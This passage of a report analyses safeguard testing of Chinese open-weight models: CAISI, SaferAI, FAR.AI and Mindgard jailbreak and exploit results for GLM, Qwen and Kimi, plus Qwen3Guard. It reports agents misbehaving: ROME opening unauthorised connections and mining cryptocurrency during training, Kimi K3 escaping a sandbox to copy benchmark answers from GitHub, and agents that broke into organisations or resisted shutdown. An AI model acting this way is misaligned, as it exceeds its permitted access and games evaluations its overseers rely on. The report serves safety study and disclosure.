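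The same model therefore refused most written requests for help with an attack but built working attack code over many steps. CAISI attributes this to safeguards that do not fully prevent help with offensive tasks when nothing in the request is overtly malicious.

### Biology

CAISI also asked the models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 gave full answers more often than the American models, with and without a public jailbreak, and its answers contained more relevant detail. It answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models. As in the cyber test, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

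CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it might not help anyone build a weapon. The result shows that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse less in biology than American developers trained their models to, or that the American filters blocked more. CAISI's figures cannot separate these explanations because it tested the American models with their filters on.

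### SaferAI's test

In August 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public interface. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks, which covered work with both legitimate and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

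SaferAI's "refused none" result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The different ways of running the model cannot explain this. CAISI ran the bare weights, while SaferAI used Z.ai's own service, where any filters Z.ai added would have produced more refusals. SaferAI's result also suggests that any such filters let this kind of work through.

The more likely explanation is that SaferAI gave the model tasks to carry out, while CAISI asked it 30 questions that stated a harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's cyber tests or in the exploit part of CAISI's assessment, so the two groups' results agree where their cyber tests are comparable.

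The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI keeps its questions private and does not say whether they mentioned a harmful aim, so wording may not fully explain why GLM-5.2 refused some of them. SaferAI may also have chosen tasks closer to ordinary laboratory work.

### Coverage and robustness

These results show the difference between two properties of a safeguard:

- **Coverage** is how much of the harmful work a safeguard catches when the user asks for it without any trick.
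- **Robustness** is how well the safeguard holds when the user tries to get around it, for example with a jailbreak.

If an attacker asked GLM-5.2 in one message for code that takes over a browser and said he planned to break into a company, the model would probably refuse, even if he added a public jailbreak. This resistance is called robustness, and GLM-5.2 did moderately well on it. But CAISI's evidence suggests that the model would start work if he instead gave it the vulnerable software and the patch and asked for the strongest exploit it could build. The code would be just as dangerous, but the attacker would not have bypassed the safeguard, because it did not cover the request.

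The choice of test requests can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In an invented example, 50 requests for harmful cyber work state a criminal purpose and another 50 look like ordinary engineering tasks. The model refuses 45 of the first group, even with a jailbreak, and none of the second. A tester who uses only the first group will report an attack success rate of 10%, while one who uses all 100 requests will report 55%. An attacker who has noticed the pattern will use only the second kind of request and succeed every time.

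DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the opposite weakness. In FAR.AI's test it refused every direct request but gave way to simple jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 was more robust but had a large gap in coverage. Both models would have looked safe if testers had only asked blunt questions. It took a jailbreak to find V4 Pro's weakness and a realistic task to find GLM-5.2's, so a developer who learned the American lesson about jailbreaks and tested only for those would have missed the gap in GLM-5.2.

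It is less clear that GLM-5.2 should have refused the exploit tasks. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and ExploitBench is legitimate research. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 in July to analyse code from a break-in at the company, because American models would not. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

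Both men have a point, and a model cannot tell a defender from an attacker by the text of a request, since both may type the same words. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic check who is asking by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models that are most capable of writing exploits. Z.ai could do the same on its own service, but not for weights that people have downloaded. An open-weight developer has to either refuse exploit work to everyone, including defenders, or allow it to everyone, including attackers. Even if the developer chooses refusal, attackers can still remove it. CAISI mentions abliteration, a method of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing, and treats its own results as the least that a determined user could get.

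### What Z.ai did before it opened GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. It used the same base model and improved it only through further training. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

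| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, shorter time limit) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

Z.ai published these figures itself. CAISI independently scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's 24.4%, which is a reason to take the rest of that row seriously. GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by less than one point in a single run of 1,507 tasks, effectively a tie. The ExploitGym comparison is less reliable because, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, Z.ai did not measure the two American models itself. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than GLM-5.2 on both exploit tests, and GLM-5.2 had never refused those tasks.

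In response, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it completed safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

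Z.ai says it added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report. The first two appear to run on Z.ai's servers, so only the training would reach people who download the weights. That training may not address the gap CAISI found. GLM-5.2 already rejected most openly malicious tasks, but the gap was in tasks that did not look malicious, and Z.ai has not said whether the new training covers those.

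According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days before its own deadline. The accompanying model card has a long table of capability scores and careful notes on how Z.ai obtained them. It has no results on refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking or biology. It also omits what the safety evaluation found and whether it led to any changes, so outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai did between the announcement and the release.

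Z.ai did add a licence condition that requires a company to pass its security review before using the model commercially, if the company sells access to the model and has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which probably have the best security already, but not small hosts or anyone who runs the model privately. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has no such condition, and by early September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

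Z.ai also makes a case for openness. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but the warning is consistent with the scores Z.ai published.

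### GLM-5.2 against the five lessons

GLM-5.2 does best at resisting hijacking. CAISI's earlier tests had found DeepSeek's R1-0528 far easier to hijack than American models, but GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese open-weight model can resist every public attack in such a test. Z.ai reported no agent-security results of its own, so it is unknown whether the company deliberately trained for this.

GLM-5.2's refusals partly match the American record. The model resisted public jailbreaks without any filter, which V4 Pro could not do. But there is no sign that Z.ai ran a separate filter capable of catching exploit work in summer 2026, and SaferAI's test is evidence that it did not. Z.ai describes such a filter only for GLM-5.3.

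Z.ai did not apply the lesson on dangerous-capability tests to GLM-5.2. At release it published coding scores but no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards. It also published no safety framework for the model, although the company, then called Zhipu, had signed the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. With GLM-5.3 it published cyber scores and waited before releasing the weights. This was progress, and it came weeks before other Chinese developers began reducing their models' cyber capabilities. Z.ai still published no comparable figures for biology.

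There is little evidence about how Z.ai monitors its agents, and the company has not said whether anyone watches them while they run. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, it let the agents reach only a short list of websites needed to install software, "to prevent the agent from cheating". On one coding benchmark, it also used fixed rules and a second model to block forbidden actions such as unauthorised downloads. Both measures address the kind of cheating that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Agents limited to permitted sites can still escape, however, as OpenAI's did through a store of software packages they were allowed to use.

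Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings, and in June it had not responded when Axios asked about GLM-5.2. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that model of being an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers without permission. CAISI published its finding on exploit work four weeks before Z.ai announced new protections for GLM-5.3. Z.ai therefore had time to act on the finding, but it has not said that it did.

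## Alibaba's Qwen and the tests run on it in China

The Chinese state institute that tested nine of Alibaba's Qwen models in July 2025 mostly withheld the models' names, whereas CAISI named the models when it published its results on DeepSeek and Z.ai. The most detailed evidence on Qwen's safeguards comes from Alibaba's own papers, where the results are sometimes less favorable than in the official tests.

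### Qwen's reach and Alibaba's safety record

Qwen is one of the most downloaded open-weight model families. Shenzhen Government Online reported that on 31 July 2025 it was close behind Z.ai's GLM-4.5 on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, and that eight of the top ten came from China. Low prices also draw American programmers to Chinese coding models. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton included Qwen3-Coder in security trials in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

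Other developers build on Qwen's weights. Outside researchers used them to make SCM-7B and PolyGuard-Qwen, two filters that catch harmful text, and *PGuard* (2026) presents a filter that uses signals from inside Qwen models. Weaknesses and improvements in Qwen's training can therefore spread to products that do not carry its name.

The newsletter Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* rated Alibaba's technical report on a Qwen image model in August 2025 as more transparent than Western equivalents, but that report was not about safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the institute behind the July tests, covers Alibaba's safety practices in its 2025 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. It uses Alibaba as an example of a company that sets compliance rules for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's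 life. For severe risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, its example is OpenAI. Alibaba was among the companies that helped with the report and could have offered an example of its own, so the choice of OpenAI is weak evidence that Alibaba had no published rules for such risks.

HELM AIR, a public benchmark from Stanford University that includes Qwen, gives models requests that laws or company policies forbid and scores how consistently they decline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades Alibaba and other AI companies on safety, collected scores for eight models in *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Qwen3-235B scored 0.79 out of 1, behind only GPT-5 (0.93) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.90). It scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.71), Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air (0.55) and DeepSeek's R1 (0.48).

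The Qwen entry was a compressed copy of the open weights, so Alibaba's filters probably didn't affect the result. The result agrees with DeepSeek's earlier finding that Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers about half as often as R1. Qwen's refusal training was good for an open-weight model in 2025, at least against requests without much disguise. It was weakest on system and operational risks, which include attacks on computer systems. It scored 0.61 there, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5.

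### CAICT's tests of July 2025

CAICT tested 15 coding models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It put one model in the "controllable" risk class, three in low, nine in medium and two in high. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, drew attention to the results in his ChinAI newsletter (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). He found the tests intriguing but noted that CAICT had anonymised most of what it reported.

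CAICT says it builds its coding tests from pieces of real open-source software, which it turns into malicious instructions using prompt attacks. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of coding work and 13 methods of attack. This is a serious test of the first American lesson, but it measures only coding, so a model rated low-risk could still give dangerous answers about biology.

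CAICT rated at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models as medium risk or worse, and possibly all nine, since only four of the 15 models tested landed in the two safest classes. Without names, the counts don't show whether either high-risk model was a Qwen model, or whether Alibaba did better than its rivals. Models from one family also tend to share training data and methods, so the 15 results are less independent than they look.

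Other results in the same CAICT research are even harder to use. CAICT reported that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack. That means the rate tripled, but without the starting rate, it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate. The test found sensitive content in 6% of R1's reasoning.

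CAICT works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register, with tests in June and July followed by certificates and published results. Anonymity may help it recruit companies, since some might stay away if they risked a public "high risk" label. But an anonymous table does not help a business choose between Qwen and GLM, and outsiders cannot check whether the next version of a high-risk model is any better. Other developers also cannot find out which model failed and study its training.

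### An old jailbreak on Qwen-3-Max

In late 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-R1 with a simple jailbreak that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. Both chatbots gave him instructions for making drugs, poisons, explosives and a biological weapon, and Qwen-3-Max gave more detail than R1. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole in both English and Chinese, and it terminated the project's accounts after a single such prompt.

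This was a small journalistic test. Colville does not say how many attempts he made or how he checked that the instructions were accurate. He contrasts his five minutes with the seven hours AISI needed to break some models, but those were the models that held out longest. The test cannot be used to estimate an attack success rate or to rank Qwen against R1.

It does show that Alibaba had missed a very old public jailbreak. One success is enough to show that, just as one reused jailbreak was enough to show that DeepSeek had not fixed V4 Pro. Colville used Alibaba's chatbot rather than a downloaded copy, so Alibaba could have screened his messages. OpenAI's response suggests how much protection a service can add, because closing an account stops someone from rewording his request and trying again, at least until he opens another account.

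Colville finds it contradictory that China regulates AI heavily but lags on a basic safeguard. He argues that economic and strategic goals often override safety in practice. His test cannot establish this, because a company might also miss an old jailbreak if nobody was responsible for checking.

### Qwen3Guard, a filter that anyone can download

Alibaba had published a tool for this kind of problem, Qwen3Guard, only weeks earlier. Its Qwen team describes the tool in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025). Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a language model that labels other text as safe or harmful. It comes in three sizes and handles 119 languages and dialects, and its licence lets anyone use it for free.

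A business puts the guard between its users and its chatbot. One version reads a complete message or answer, labels it safe, controversial or unsafe, and names the kind of harm. The categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and, for users' messages only, jailbreaks. This version also records whether the chatbot refused. A streaming version checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, so the business can stop a harmful answer partway through. DeepSeek's keyword-triggered filter for R1 reviewed only finished exchanges.

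The "controversial" label covers text that some people would consider harmful and others would not. A strict business can block this text, and a more permissive one can allow it. To find such cases, the Qwen team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, and marked the texts that they classified differently. The team drew on more than 1.19 million examples, including paired questions such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

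The team measured the guard with F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). A guard that flags 90 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones has a precision of 75%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of about 82 out of 100.

On seven English tests of users' messages, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. But that average uses the better of the strict and lenient settings on each test. With one setting throughout, as most businesses would run it, the average falls to about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen. Qwen3Guard's lead on chatbots' answers is more reliable, since it scored 83.6 in the strict setting alone, against 79.9 for the best rival.

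Qwen3Guard's biggest lead is in Chinese, partly because the Qwen team included its own test on politically sensitive topics. No rival scored above 48.3 on the users' messages in that test, while the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6. Without the test, its lead over PolyGuard-Qwen on Chinese messages shrinks from about 17 points to 5. A guard for the Chinese market has to enforce Chinese content rules, which a foreign developer would have had little reason to train for.

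All these scores measure how well the guard labels texts that researchers had already collected. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the guard lets it through, and a good F1 score does not rule that out.

### Guarding a model and training it

The Qwen team also used the guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small Qwen model. The team had the model answer harmful requests, many of them disguised, and rewarded it according to the guard's verdicts. It tried two rewards, one that counted only safety and one that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals. The team then tested the trained models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from the same public collection as the training requests. It used two other judges to avoid grading the models with the guard that had trained them. The table gives the results with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

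| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers (judge: WildGuard) | Safe answers (judge: Qwen3-235B) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The ordinary Qwen3-4B gave unsafe answers to between a third and a half of the requests, depending on the judge. The model rewarded only for safety learned to refuse nearly everything. The mixed reward worked much better, though the two judges gave different estimates of how much unsafe text remained. The safer model scored slightly lower on some tests, falling from 55.9 to 51.2 on hard science questions when it reasoned step by step. The gains may be smaller for requests unlike those in the collection.

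By October 2025 Alibaba therefore had a method that made an open-weight model much safer without teaching it to refuse everything. That improvement is part of the weights, so it reaches everyone who downloads the model. Qwen3Guard, like DeepSeek's filter, is a separate program that an attacker can leave out, though a business can run it beside any chatbot, including those Alibaba did not make. According to CAICT, companies that build on open models can add guardrails afterwards but cannot effectively prevent risks that come from inside the model.

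The Qwen team reported this experiment for one small model. Alibaba has not disclosed whether it used the same method on its larger models, or whether Qwen3Guard was screening Qwen-3-Max when Colville tested it. If Qwen3Guard was running, it failed to block a trick that had been known for a long time.

The guard has nevertheless helped people outside China. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses the largest version of Qwen3Guard. Alibaba compared Qwen3Guard with guards from Meta, Google and Nvidia and tested it on Western benchmarks, so the company clearly knew the American lesson about separate filters.

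### The ROME agent

In December 2025 a team affiliated with Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper about ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step work. The team built ROME on a Qwen3 model and trained it on more than a million records of agents at work. In a passage about training data, the team discloses that ROME misused the company's computers during training, but does not say when.

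Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

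The matching times and the agent's own logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. The evidence for why it did so is much weaker. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, but reports no experiment that isolates the cause and does not explain why a reward for completing tasks would lead an agent to mine cryptocurrency. It also gives no figure for how often this happened.

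The team searched its logs for similar behaviour and sorted what it found into problems of security, control and trustworthiness. It then built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a prompt, a code repository or a tool. The team used these tasks to produce examples of safe conduct, which it added to the agent's training. The training therefore addressed the American lesson about agent hijacking as well as unprompted misbehaviour. The team published no before-and-after comparison of the unsafe behaviour, so it is unclear how well the training worked.

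In describing its response, the team does not mention tighter network limits or closer monitoring. Elsewhere in the paper, it says that its sandbox software restricts each sandbox's network access, so either those restrictions were not in force during the incident or the agent got around them. An ordinary firewall, meant to protect the servers from any kind of attack, raised the alarm.

US developers could have learned this lesson from China. The paper was in English and came out about seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It showed that an agent in training could reach beyond its sandbox without being told to, and that comparing network alerts with the agent's logs could expose this. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta acted on the paper.

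The warning might have changed little at OpenAI, which already knew the value of monitoring but had not applied it to the tests in question. Anthropic had more to gain because it believed its test machines were offline. A routine check of outgoing traffic in early 2026 could have shown otherwise before April, when the earliest break-in it later found took place. But the team had put its warning inside a paper about building coding agents, with no date and no separate incident report, so safety staff elsewhere could easily have missed it.

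American warnings reached China more easily. CAICT's governance report, published in January 2026, discusses models that resist shutdown and blackmail their testers, naming OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as examples. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding found that the report also cites German jailbreak research, and described Chinese scholars and policymakers as "very plugged into" global developments. Chinese companies are less well informed about one another. CAICT complains that they have no shared platform for exchanging information about flaws, incidents and defences, so most of them cannot draw on others' experience when something goes wrong.

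## Moonshot's Kimi models and a warning left unanswered

China has no shared platform for reporting AI flaws, so Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, emailed Moonshot AI in July 2026 after jailbreaking two of its Kimi models. Mindgard says it heard nothing until the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot's case is a direct example of why developers should answer outsiders, a rule that has so far rested on an analogy with a failure inside OpenAI.

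### From K2.6 to K3.1 Pro

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023, according to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*. By July 2026 it was worth $35 billion, second only to DeepSeek among China's private AI companies. Its main investors include Alibaba and Tencent, which make competing models. Yang graduated from Russ Salakhutdinov's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2026). He therefore knew American research first-hand, but he was there in 2019, years before the failures behind the five lessons.

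Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026, according to Jay Kim of the AI vendor Miraflow. The model has a trillion parameters. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, presents it as suited to long coding jobs and to "swarms", in which many agents share one task. Kim says a swarm can have up to 300 agents.

K3 followed on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest model whose weights anyone could download. It came close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks at a slightly lower cost (The Decoder, 2026), but was well behind them in mathematics and cyber work. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised its weights by 4 November. K3.1 Pro appears to be K3 with much more reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

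### What Moonshot says about safety

Moonshot documents its capability tests carefully. The model card *Kimi K3* names the software Moonshot ran around the model in coding tests, gives the settings for each type of question, and explains where it got its rivals' scores. Moonshot's statements about safety are harder to check. When it eventually wrote to Mindgard, it said its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests, but the passage it shared with the BBC contained no figure.

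Moonshot has been more specific about how K3 behaves as an agent, warning of "excessive proactiveness", according to the security vendor Penligent. Because Moonshot trained K3 for long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets an ambiguous instruction or a small problem. Moonshot advises developers who need tight control to write explicit limits into the model's instructions. Penligent, which has a commercial interest in such concerns, gives the example of a coding agent that meets a login error and searches the computer for passwords.

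The warning is useful, but it relies on whoever runs the model to act on it. Such an instruction can help a good deal, as it did in Fangcun's shutdown tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro with a launch post instead of a technical report. Maier describes most of the post as a list of benchmark gains, with one unusual section on how Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it. Moonshot did this and published a result before releasing the weights, so nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out.

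### The government test of K3

AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were public and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. CAISI had found the same weakness in GLM-5.2's safeguards two weeks earlier.

On ExploitBench, one of the two tests the institutes used, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result on the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

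The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

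One success in ten gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had made sure that a route through it existed. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights can repeat the attempt as often as their computing budget allows.

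The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The scores therefore compare ability and do not show that American safeguards are better. The separate finding about K3's own safeguards probably covers more than the model itself. K3's weights were not yet out, so the institutes must have reached it through someone's servers, where a filter could have run.

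*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) provides evidence that Moonshot does run a filter on its own service. The small independent audit compared K3 on that service, with the filter active, to the official weights running without a filter on another company's servers. If the institutes also used Moonshot's service, the filter let exploit work through, as Z.ai's service apparently did in SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2.

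Moonshot published the weights after the institutes had reported. It could have waited, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, though apparently no Chinese developer had done so by then.

### Mindgard's warning

Mindgard found in July that a series of complex instructions could make K2.6 and K3 Swarm, a version of K3, ignore their safety training. The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays the BBC's report. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi also volunteered ideas on other harmful subjects and became "inventive and creative".

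Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. By Mindgard's account, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment in September, at least five weeks after the first email. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, so the email probably came too late to change them. Moonshot could still have added a filter to its own service or warned businesses running the models.

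Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard. It also said it welcomed outside contributions as essential to building better and safer AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. But it criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Garraghan replied that Mindgard had told Moonshot first and withheld the key details of its method.

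The criticism would be stronger if Moonshot had replied in August. Publishing a weakness tells attackers where to look, which is why researchers usually warn the developer first and may agree to wait. Moonshot could have answered the email and asked for more time. Waiting would also have protected fewer people than with a closed model, since Moonshot cannot patch downloaded copies.

Moonshot's remark about its refusal rate may well be true, but it does not address Mindgard's warning. A model can refuse almost every plain request and still be jailbroken, as V4 Pro was. Moonshot has not said whether its internal tests included jailbreaks.

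Mindgard's evidence also has limits. The company sells security testing, so a frightening result is good publicity. Mint notes that Mindgard's researchers did not establish whether the advice on weapons or assassinations would work. None of the press reports gives an attack success rate, so the findings cannot be compared with CAISI's or FAR.AI's. Still, ynet reports that Moonshot did not reject the findings. Mindgard also argued that the safeguards should have prevented these conversations whether or not the advice was accurate.

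Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code and connect to the internet, making the model a base for cyberattacks. This claim is harder to judge because press accounts differ on whose computers would run the code. Ynet writes that they would be Moonshot's, while Mint refers only to computing resources connected to the model. If the computers are Moonshot's, the company can fix the flaw itself and had good reason to answer quickly. If the attacker is running his own copy of K2.6, he already controls the computer, and the jailbreak adds little.

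Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, argued for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. This is easier when the model runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic recently said it had detected and stopped attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons. Moonshot could do the same, but only for customers of its own service.

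### K3 leaves a sandbox

While Mindgard waited, another security company, the US-based Frontier Security, reported on 6 August that K3 had got out of a sandbox during a cyber test. Early reports made this sound like a break-out from a government facility. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the environment to Britain's AI institute, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) called it a British government testing environment.

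Frontier ran the test on its own, using Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI publishes. AISI said that it had no part in the test and that the tool had no "inherent vulnerability", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier agrees that network settings in its environment made the escape possible.

K3 used the opening to reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It copied the benchmark's official files and searched them for solutions instead of solving the tasks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. The researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving a test's measured goal in a way the tester did not intend.

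Forkast describes a dispute over whether the settings or the model was at fault. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, blames both. He told Wired that his company had found a leak, and that K3's use of it suggested the model lacked "the same internal guardrails" as American models. The claim about the leak is well supported. To support the claim about guardrails, Frontier would have to put an American model in the same leaky sandbox and see whether it stayed inside, and the press coverage mentions no such comparison. Frontier also warned that other strong reasoning models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut. If so, the episode shows little about K3 in particular.

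The American incidents also make Singer's comparison doubtful. There too, agents on a cyber test reached the internet because people had misjudged the sandbox, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models then broke into real organisations, which K3 did not try to do.

K3 may have had no reason to attack anyone. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that it could cheat with answers that were freely available online. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers that were not public. Nobody knows what K3 would have done if the files had been behind a password. Its restraint and its cheating are therefore both weak evidence of whether it is safer or more dangerous than the American models.

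Singer also told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model". But copying public files takes little hacking skill, and AISI and CAISI had measured K3's cyber ability as well below that of the best American models. His concern about access is sounder, because anyone can run K3 in a badly configured environment without Moonshot monitoring it.

### What had changed by November

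K3.1 Pro came out almost three months after Mindgard's first email. In FAR.AI's tests, it answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% under a simple, reusable attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

The low figure is consistent with Moonshot's claim about refusals. The high one is a maximum, so the attack may have worked less well in some areas, but FAR.AI got harmful help in every area it tested. FAR.AI had found the same pattern in V4 Pro that spring and published the result. Moonshot had both this public example from a Chinese competitor and a private warning about its own models, yet a simple jailbreak still worked on K3.1 Pro. It is not known whether Mindgard's jailbreak still works on K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot may have fixed that one and missed others.

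Some American companies have the same problem. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading closed models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. xAI and Google can add filters around their closed models, so open weights alone do not explain weak resistance to jailbreaks.

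The clearest progress between K2.6 and K3.1 Pro is in cyber risk. Moonshot released K3 with safeguards that permitted exploit work. Three months later it reduced its next model's hacking skills and published the results, although The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified them. The change does not address Mindgard's findings, since removing hacking material does not stop a model from giving advice on biological weapons or assassinations.

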